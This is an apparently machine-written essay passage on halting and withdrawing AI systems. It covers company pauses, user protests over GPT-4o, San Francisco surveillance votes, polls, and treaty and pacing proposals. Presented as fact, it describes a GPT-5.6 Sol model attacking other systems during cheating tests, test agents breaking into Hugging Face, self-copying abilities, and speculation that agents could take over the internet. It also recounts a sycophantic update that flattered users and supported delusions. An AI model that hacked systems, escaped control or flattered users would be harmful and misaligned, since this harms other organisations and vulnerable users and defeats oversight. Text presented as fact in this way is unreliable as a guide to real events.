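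Crossing the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. It made the company's plans for stronger security and monitoring more urgent, brought the commitments about competitors closer to applying, and could require an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to halt training if a model reached the next level before its safeguards were ready. Techkoll also reported that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build its own successors.

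Anthropic did delay a model that month, but Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary precaution. In an essay published on November 30, he disclosed that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. Lotz reported that Amodei wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

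Amodei cited no test result that led to the delay or that would end it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It kept smaller research projects going, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time, so the six-week delay overstates how much the company slowed down.

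Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build better ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is short, but it starts automatically, so nobody at Anthropic has to decide that a model looks dangerous.

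### Withholding a model and withdrawing one

None of these decisions removed a product from public use. OpenAI halted systems running inside the company, but it did not announce that it was withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had attacked other systems in more than half of the cheating tests. OpenAI had run those tests without the public version's hacking safeguards, and it believes that its public safeguards at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That may justify keeping the model in service, but OpenAI published no result that would have forced it to reconsider. Anthropic's delay also left its current models on sale, as Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

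The frameworks were mostly written for models that do not exist yet. Perez finds a similar gap in the companies' more recent calls to slow AI development, which do not specify how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a procedure for models already in use. If the company discovered that a model on the market was more capable than its tests had shown, it would stop supplying new customers and check whether existing uses posed a serious risk. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Anthropic expected that in most cases it would not have to withdraw a model, because its tests would give early warning. It also planned for customers to keep their current models during any pause in training.

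The current version has no equivalent procedure. Anthropic assesses the risks of its public models in its reports and could decide to withdraw one, but no finding requires it to. So when officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it had no published standard of its own for judging whether Amazon's discovery was serious enough to justify withdrawing the model.

Companies have good reason to treat delaying a model's release differently from withdrawing a model already in use. A delay costs the company future revenue, while a withdrawal can also disrupt hospitals, software firms and anyone else who has built on the model. But dangerous abilities often become known only after release, when many more people have tried to find them. A company could promise to suspend new sign-ups if outside testers confirmed a serious weakness, and to limit existing customers to vetted uses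 until it had fixed the problem. These restrictions would cause less disruption than a complete withdrawal, so the company would be more likely to keep its promise.

### Promises that their makers can rewrite

One argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to write good thresholds. Anthropic's experience supports this. It originally treated early signs that a model could copy itself as a reason for level 3 safeguards, then concluded that the abilities it had described did not require them. It revised its definition of automated AI research in April and July 2026, and admits that the definition "has proven difficult to operationalize". A company that followed its first thresholds mechanically would have caused false alarms and might have missed dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

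The other argument is about competition. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. According to Semafor, one Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member wrote that the company should avoid binding itself in advance.

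Critics can reply that a promise binds nobody if the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them after consulting the Trust. The procedure was basically the same in 2023, when the promise to pause was supposed to be firm. Anthropic dropped the promise before ever having to make the sacrifice it was designed for. The company says that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen".

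The policy still makes it harder for Anthropic to abandon a promise quietly. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes, so anyone can see what it gave up and when. About once a year, it must also commission an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures. Employees and customers who relied on a promise can then object, but these rules do not give anyone outside the company the right to enforce it.

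The argument about crude thresholds justifies changing the tests, but not dropping the duty to stop when a good test indicates danger. The 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to correct a test that proved too cautious. The argument about competitors is stronger, but it applies mainly to long pauses. OpenAI stopped important training for two weeks and Anthropic postponed a model for at least six weeks, both without any guarantee that their rivals would do the same. Both companies could probably keep an unconditional promise to stop for a short fixed period after a serious warning. Any extension could depend on what they found and what their rivals were doing.

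Amodei now wants a law that would let government agencies block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as quoted by Slashdot. The proposal resembles Anthropic's 2023 promise, which is no longer in its policy, but it would apply to every developer and companies could not rewrite it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

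### The White House Accord and the staff statement

A company that judges its own models also controls most of the evidence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on September 12, argues that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. One of its proposals is to place independent evaluators inside the companies, with the same kind of access as employees. Perez records that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, though coordinating a slowdown across companies is a separate problem from judging a single model.

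The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later in September. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for evaluators, and that Anthropic has since begun working with some evaluators. They could make it harder for a company to ignore its own test results, but access alone would not let them stop a model. They would have to persuade the company or a government with the power to act.

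In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement on the pace of automated AI development. According to Perez, they called for an international capacity to slow it deliberately, and the signatories included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

Their concern with development as well as release fits the Hugging Face break-in, which had just happened. The agents that broke in came from an internal test, so a promise covering only release would not have prevented it.

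Anthropic's policy gives employees more protection for raising safety concerns than influence over the company's decisions. At least 200 employees must receive an unredacted copy of each Risk Report. Employees can report violations of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to retaliate against them or use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But if the company has followed every procedure, an employee who believes a model is too dangerous has no violation to report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can go ahead despite the objection.

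## Users, voters and local governments

Some Anthropic employees can read the company's full risk reports, but users of an AI system often learn of a change only when it reaches them, and they usually have no right to have it reversed. Users still helped reverse two OpenAI decisions in 2025, both involving GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April, they helped get a bad update rolled back, and in August they got OpenAI to restore the model after withdrawing it.

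### The flattering update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans.

The update reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company monitored early usage and user feedback over the next two days and by Sunday had decided to act. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the whole episode lasted five days.

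Users had also helped cause the problem. OpenAI had trained the update partly on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Before the launch, the company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The update also did well in formal tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

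Users therefore gave OpenAI two opposite signals within a few weeks. A rating records whether someone liked one answer when they read it. The complaints came after many people had used the model for a few days, and perhaps after they had seen online that it praised everyone else just as warmly. A company that wants to follow its users still has to choose which signal to trust.

OpenAI promised to block future launches when testers had doubts of this kind, even if users seemed happy. It also said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behavior. Neither gave users a vote. In April, OpenAI made the decision to reverse the update using evidence from users. The decision was easy because the company also disliked the update and had the earlier version ready.

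### The withdrawal that users undid

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, with no transition period. The next day Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would come back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. By August 12 every paying user could choose it again, but free users could not.

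In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts from that week. About 27% expressed an attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about users' rights (28% against 15%). Lai concludes that the way OpenAI imposed the change helped to turn private disappointment into a campaign, though the data show only a correlation between mentioning a loss of choice and claiming rights.

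Those posts came from 381 accounts, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Many more people must have complained in other languages, on other sites or without the hashtag, but the protesters were still a tiny share of the people affected by the switch. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions.

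Lai uses a distinction from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that unhappy customers can either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Many of the protesters felt unable to leave, because the companion they wanted existed only on OpenAI's service, so they complained instead. OpenAI had good reason to listen, since it still had the model and could satisfy its most committed customers by adding it to a menu.

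Bringing GPT-4o back looks less harmless if the model was bad for some of its users. OpenAI had withdrawn it partly to spare people from choosing among confusingly named models, and did not present the withdrawal as an emergency safety measure. But a few days before the withdrawal, in a post that Willison quotes, the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. If that was a sufficient reason to withdraw the model, bringing it back was a missed stop, and some of the people most at risk may have campaigned for it.

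*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen without any scheming by the model, since people defend what they are fond of. Some users told OpenAI that GPT-4o had helped them with anxiety or depression, and losing that support overnight could also harm them. Nobody had measured which danger was greater, and it could not be judged from the number of angry posts.

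### The retirement that users failed to stop

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Altman had promised in August "plenty of notice" before any such step, and users got fifteen days. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models offered the warmth and creative help that people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure probably understates the demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, about 700,000 if ChatGPT had as many users as in the previous August.

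The second protest was long and well organised. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 messages posted under one hashtag by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement, which OpenAI carried out anyway. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal substitute.

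It is hard to say why the first protest worked and the second did not. By February, users had received some notice, the replacements had improved, and OpenAI had spent six months watching most of its customers move on. The volume of protest clearly did not decide the outcome. Users could make a withdrawal more damaging to OpenAI, but once the company was willing to accept the damage, they had nobody to appeal to.

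OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says developers could still use GPT-4o after it was retired from ChatGPT, through the company's API, the service for building products on its models. According to Wu, OpenAI removed the latest ChatGPT version from the API on February 17 and left an older one from November 2024. A withdrawal for safety reasons would have had to end API access too.

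### San Francisco bans facial recognition

Residents have firmer power over the systems their own government uses. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, several of them used by public bodies, and found that the owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. They picked well-documented cases, so this is not a typical success rate. They describe abandonment as a decision that people in charge make "from above", usually after calls "from below". In a city, residents can also vote out the people in charge.

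On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's elected Board of Supervisors voted to ban the use of facial recognition by the police and all other city departments. *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reported that the city was the first in the US to do so. The vote completed a city policy review that began in 2014 over the false arrest of Denise Green.

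The ban made it unlawful for a department to buy, keep or use the technology, so the Board was claiming authority over systems already in service. *Stop Secret Surveillance Ordinance & Facial Recognition Ban*, a fact sheet from the sponsor, Supervisor Aaron Peskin, confirms that the wider ordinance covered existing technology. Departments could keep other surveillance tools but had to write a policy for each one and get the Board's approval, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*. The Board was regulating only the city's own conduct, so shops, landlords and federal agents could still use facial recognition.

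Later in 2019, an amendment by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors let departments acquire and keep facial recognition technology under certain conditions. Without it, a ban on possession would have covered even a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner. The amendment also barred lawsuits over violations that the city corrected promptly after a complaint. Residents, unlike ChatGPT's users, could therefore still sue over a violation that the city left in place.

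### When voters decide directly

In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which loosened the limits on police surveillance. A 2019 law had required the police to get the Board of Supervisors' approval before using a new surveillance tool. They may now use one for up to a year before submitting a policy for it, and may keep using it after that unless the Board rejects the policy by ordinance.

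Under the new rule, a new tool stays in service if the San Francisco Board of Supervisors does nothing, whereas inaction used to keep it out of service. This is the opposite of a sunset clause's effect. Delay was already common. In 2024, five years after the original law, the Board passed an ordinance that still had to deal with existing technology awaiting an approved policy.

Proposition E also gave the police chief the final say over new public safety cameras. According to the San Francisco Police Department's *Chapter 19*, the chief must consider a summary of residents' views after a community meeting, but residents cannot veto a camera. The ban on facial recognition is still in the city's code, but police cameras and drones are now exempt from the chapter that contains it, so whether the ban still covers them is open to dispute.

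Proposition E is a rare example of a popular vote with legal force over surveillance systems in use, and it made those systems harder to stop. In 2020, by contrast, California's voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have upheld a law replacing cash bail with risk assessments, many of them produced by algorithms. The vote prevented a statewide system but did not end the use of such tools in some counties that already had them.

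Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study a question and make recommendations, have also discussed AI in several countries. None appears to have had the power to order a deployed system switched off.

### Limits on AI in schools

School districts can act faster than a city-wide vote can because they already decide what students use in class. In September 2026, the two largest US districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students.

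In both cities the district acted as a deployer, like the Spanish ambulance service in the European example. A district can ban a product because it decides that children learn better without it, and does not have to prove that the product is defective. But the ban ends only the school's use. A student can still open ChatGPT on a phone at home, and the company that runs the service does not have to change anything.

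### What polls on a pause measure

Voters have had no direct say over frontier models, though pollsters often ask about them. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll as showing that half of Americans favour a pause. Public First conducted it online for Politico on September 13–15, 2026, among 2,064 US adults. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) paraphrases the two options offered. Of the respondents, 48% chose the view that AI is already "good enough" and development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the view that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

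The wording probably affected the result. The first option combines a view about how good AI is with a view about what to do, and a person might accept only one of them. Neither pausing nor continuing clearly fits somebody who wants AI to advance more slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same week, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a third poll, in which 64% of 2,140 US adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% thought it was developing too slowly and about a quarter were content with the pace. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, conducted the interviews on September 24–28, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. Majorities of both parties said "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of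 Republicans).

These answers suggest broad unease, but they could not serve as an order, which has to identify a system, tell somebody to stop it and carry some consequence for refusal. Respondents gave their views on AI development in general, so it is unclear whether they would want to lose the products they use now. Officials are also free to disagree with them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

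Elections can give public opinion legal force, but slowly and imprecisely. A voter who wants a pause must find a candidate who supports one of the pause or shutdown bills in Congress and accept that candidate's views on taxes, health care and other issues. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Those people could vote and still have no clear way to express what they wanted.

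### Whether the people affected should decide

The main argument for popular authority is that people who live with a system should have a say in whether it continues, because they bear the consequences and often notice problems first. OpenAI concluded from the April episode that real-world use can reveal changes in a model's behaviour that the company's tests miss. Users and residents also have less reason than the company to explain a problem away, since they earn nothing from keeping the system running.

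But the people affected often lack the information to judge. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. Wu also reports that the company confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. People cannot easily attribute a problem to a particular version if they do not know which one they are using. The government kept its evidence for the June 2026 order against Anthropic secret, so voters could not have judged the order even if someone had asked them.

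Speed is another difficulty. San Francisco took five years to go from starting its review to a ban, which may be acceptable for a surveillance tool but not for an agent breaking into other companies' computers. User complaints got results within days in April and August 2025, but only because they went to the one company that could act at once.

The number of people who speak up can also be misleading, because a group with a strong shared interest can outweigh a larger number of scattered victims who never organise. People who loved GPT-4o knew what they were losing and could find one another through a hashtag. A person whose delusions the model had encouraged might not have recognised the harm, and a worried relative might not have been a customer.

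A formal vote also counts the quieter people, but it can let those who are less affected outvote those who are more affected. Voters across San Francisco decided Proposition E, including residents whose streets the police were unlikely to watch. Some neighbourhoods may get many more cameras than others, and their residents could lose a city-wide vote even if most of them objected.

These limits are reasons not to let the public make every decision, but the public could still have a right to start a review. If a set number of independent reports described the same harm from a recent update, the company could be required to return to the previous version for a week and publish an explanation, unless the previous version was unsafe. This rule would have suited the April update, and a false alarm would have done little harm. To keep an organised group from abusing the rule, a randomly selected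 panel could check whether the reports were genuine before any halt longer than a week.

Users should probably have less power to block a withdrawal than to request one. Lai proposes that companies plan how to retire a companion-like model, for example by offering archives, optional access to the old version, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new model. Keeping the old model available would defeat the purpose of withdrawing it if it were dangerous. The other measures would still help people leave it, and might make them less determined to keep it running.

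## Proposals for an international halt

A national shutdown order leaves developers in other countries free to carry on, much as San Francisco's ban on facial recognition bound only the city's own departments. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, developers somewhere else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

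Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think artificial superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction if companies built it with today's methods. They have drafted a treaty to let governments stop that work everywhere at once.

### The Off Switch

An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), called for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI worldwide on demand. The halt would be a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems, possibly lasting decades. Governments could build the switch before deciding whether to use it. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt that AI will escape control should want this ability, because it would also help against terrorism and conflict between states.

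The plan depends mainly on chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Large data centers are also hard to hide, because satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of electricity, to check that nobody has secretly turned them into data centers.

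Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how close each part of a halt was to being technically ready:

| Part | Ready in 2025 | Not yet developed |
|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments and inspecting data centers | Chips that securely report their own location |
| Monitoring how people use chips | Limits on computing power for training, and controls at the data center | Reliable monitoring by the chip itself or by software |
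| Limiting the spread of models | Restricting open release and giving access only to selected users | Models that run only on approved hardware or that nobody can retrain |

If governments waited too long, they would start with an emergency shutdown. In a plan that Barnett and colleagues call "Last-minute Wake-up", world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then start monitoring chips worldwide. Depending on how well monitoring works by then, they might have to shut chips off completely or could allow uses that inspectors have checked.

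According to this assessment, data centers could already install kill switches, but its ratings cover only the technology. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to even one data center in their own country. An Off Switch would require the legal authority to act quickly in every country with enough chips to matter.

### Who would decide under the draft treaty

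The draft treaty would give most of the power to the United States and China, which would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council would set policy and could act only by consensus. A technical body under a Director-General would set detailed limits and coordinate inspections, but either country could veto its decisions. The Council could later admit other states. Other treaty members could recommend amendments, but the Council could adopt amendments without their agreement.

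The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. A run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The technical body could pause a run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour, and would decide when work could resume.

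In urgent cases, the Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, unmonitored chips or research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The AI Kill Switch Act in Congress has no such sunset clause.

Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending the halt open to negotiation. They suggest that researchers should first have a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI and should agree on which methods work. Governments might also want solutions to mass unemployment or the concentration of power. Such social conditions could keep the halt in place long after the technical danger had passed.

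Most of these powers concern training, so using them would not reverse a deployment. People could keep using existing models, though any large group of chips would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues focus on training because they want to act before anyone builds a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments also have to control how people run it, which requires more intrusive monitoring.

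That point may already have passed. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for hacking, and in November Anthropic said it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Scher and colleagues say that limits on training would also be insufficient once AI can do much of the work of AI development. By their reasoning, a treaty signed now would probably need stronger powers over deployed models than their 2025 draft emphasises.

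*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book whose warning the draft treaty takes as its starting point, argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic. It argues much less fully that a treaty is the best response or that governments must adopt it now, a criticism made in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026). On timing, Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that chips will be harder to track as more countries acquire them.

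### The Pacing the Frontier statement

AI company employees made a more modest request on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In their statement "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described these as tools to use if a slowdown became necessary.

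The signatories were therefore asking for something like an Off Switch without committing themselves to a halt. They did not name a trigger or say who would confirm that it had been met. This probably made the statement easier to sign, since people who disagree about the danger can agree that governments should be prepared. Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that without this groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

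OpenAI supported the idea, saying the world might at some point need to slow AI development. Sam Altman had already said on a podcast that companies might have to pace their work so that society could prepare for new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly, as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction may build AI above a specified capability level. It recommends starting with American regulation, although the statement asked for an international effort. A domestic rule would be quicker to adopt and could give other countries something to copy, but it would leave foreign developers free to continue.

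### Amodei's evaluators and checkpoints

Dario Amodei, who had signed the statement, published his own plan on September 12. He had not supported a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI. He compares slowing down at that stage to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

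Amodei and MIRI disagree about when to stop. Amodei wants researchers to study increasingly capable models, with enough time between advances to make each model safe. MIRI wants to stop before a model becomes dangerous, because it might be impossible to recover from the first serious mistake. Amodei's approach gives researchers better evidence, but they have to recognise the danger in time.

His plan has three steps. The first is to place outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, inside each company. They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and their training. Government supervisors already work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement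 with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Perez describes the shared limits as "coordinated capability checkpoints". A developer reaching a checkpoint would take time to make its model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that it had done so. Amodei says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He considers the break-in at Hugging Face and the recent acceleration of AI research sufficient reasons to slow down now, without waiting for another accident. He thinks a more capable group of similar agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months.

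| | MIRI's draft treaty | Staff statement | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a slowdown | Computing power above a fixed limit, or worrying signs during training | Not specified | Slow down now, with further progress subject to shared limits |
| Who confirms it | American and Chinese inspectors and the technical body | Not specified | Outside evaluators inside each company |
| What companies must do | Stop the largest training runs and some research | Nothing yet | Take longer to make each model safe |

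### What has followed

Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement on the day Amodei published his essay. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the Accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it legally binding.

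The Accord supports outside checks more than it supports a slowdown. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

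The United States also agreed to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China when it hosted a Chinese state visit in September. Amodei welcomed it as a step towards the international coordination he had proposed. Scher and colleagues had listed hotlines between the two governments among the measures that could begin immediately. A hotline gives neither government the right to stop anything, but it could alert officials to an escaped agent within an hour instead of days later, when they would have fewer options.

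Amodei's proposal for shared limits has also met opposition. Competitors that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which is one reason he says such coordination needs government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Companies could use safety talks to protect their position against newcomers.

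Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. When Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the limits, though it doesn't show that his fears are insincere. In November, Amodei moved toward outside limits by proposing legislation with mandatory evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

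### A veto by a major power

Under the draft treaty, the effect of a veto depends on what the two governments disagree about. If either inspector refuses to approve a medium-sized training run, the run cannot start. But if the technical body orders a pause at an American company, the United States can veto the order, and China can do the same for a Chinese company. Either country can also block a special inspection of a suspected site on its own territory. The treaty would therefore be good at preserving the limits both countries accepted when they signed, but much worse at responding to a new danger inside one of them.

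The United States and China could still watch each other through their own intelligence services. The draft also allows any member to take "protective actions" against a forbidden project, including sabotage and military strikes, after other measures have failed or in an emergency. The Council would review each action afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, either country could presumably block a finding against itself.

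Amodei's first two steps need no consent from China, but China could keep developing AI in the meantime. If Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month American lead is still roughly right, that lead would not cover the extra year or two he wants. Slowing down uses up a lead more slowly than stopping does, and Amodei also wants to hold China back with export controls on chips. But those controls may make China less willing to join the third step. The US government can also block his plan by refusing to permit coordination between companies.

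The staff statement depends on the US government from the start. Its signatories could ask the government to build the necessary tools, but President Trump, who opposes a slowdown, could decline.

### A state that leaves

The draft treaty lets a country withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. During that year, the country must hand over or permanently disable its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making such chips. After leaving, it may still face protective actions if it works towards superintelligence.

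These terms would probably deter a small country. The United States or China seems less likely to destroy its own chip industry when withdrawing, or to bomb the other's data centers to enforce the rule. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as giving American and Chinese officials switches that could permanently disable each other's chips, or moving important facilities to other countries that could seize them. Each would make leaving harder, and a government might refuse to join for that reason.

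A company can leave a voluntary arrangement such as the Accord whenever it likes, but embedded evaluators would make it hard to leave secretly, since they would see training plans before a model came out. Evaluators at rival companies could also reassure a company that its rivals were complying, which matters because companies often speed up when they merely suspect others of cheating. Embedded evaluators would not help with a company or country that had never accepted them, and the staff statement leaves that problem to whatever tools governments develop.

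### Models already copied

All three proposals are weakest against models that people have already downloaded. Barnett and colleagues warn that if powerful models spread widely, controlling them could become impossible. Evaluators inside a company can watch what it trains next but cannot retrieve copies of an old model from other people's computers.

The treaty would give some indirect control over copied models, because running a copied model still requires chips. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This would prevent someone from secretly running thousands of copies on one large cluster, but not from running a single copy, because sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and a model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about 1,000.

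The limit would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, improved methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third of what it was the year before. If that continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, even if it worked. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research, although they say such bans are normally a bad idea.

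Companies disagree about whether to stop publishing model weights. Willison (2026) reported that an open letter supporting open models appeared shortly before the staff statement. Anthropic did not sign the letter and warned about misuse, but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. A pacing agreement that ignored open models would leave out the systems hardest to withdraw later, but restricting them would take useful tools away from researchers and small companies and make everyone more dependent on a few large developers.

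### Whether a global halt invites tyranny

A body that can stop AI everywhere would need to know where the chips are, what they are running and what leading researchers are doing. The draft treaty provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and auditors inside some organisations. Governments would also punish people who did forbidden research. A ruler could use these powers against critics, or label a rival's work dangerous to shut it down.

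Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could be misused in this way, but argue that continuing without a halt is more likely to produce tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give societies time to decide who should control it. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some research, and that narrow powers, public explanations and shared control between countries would limit abuse.

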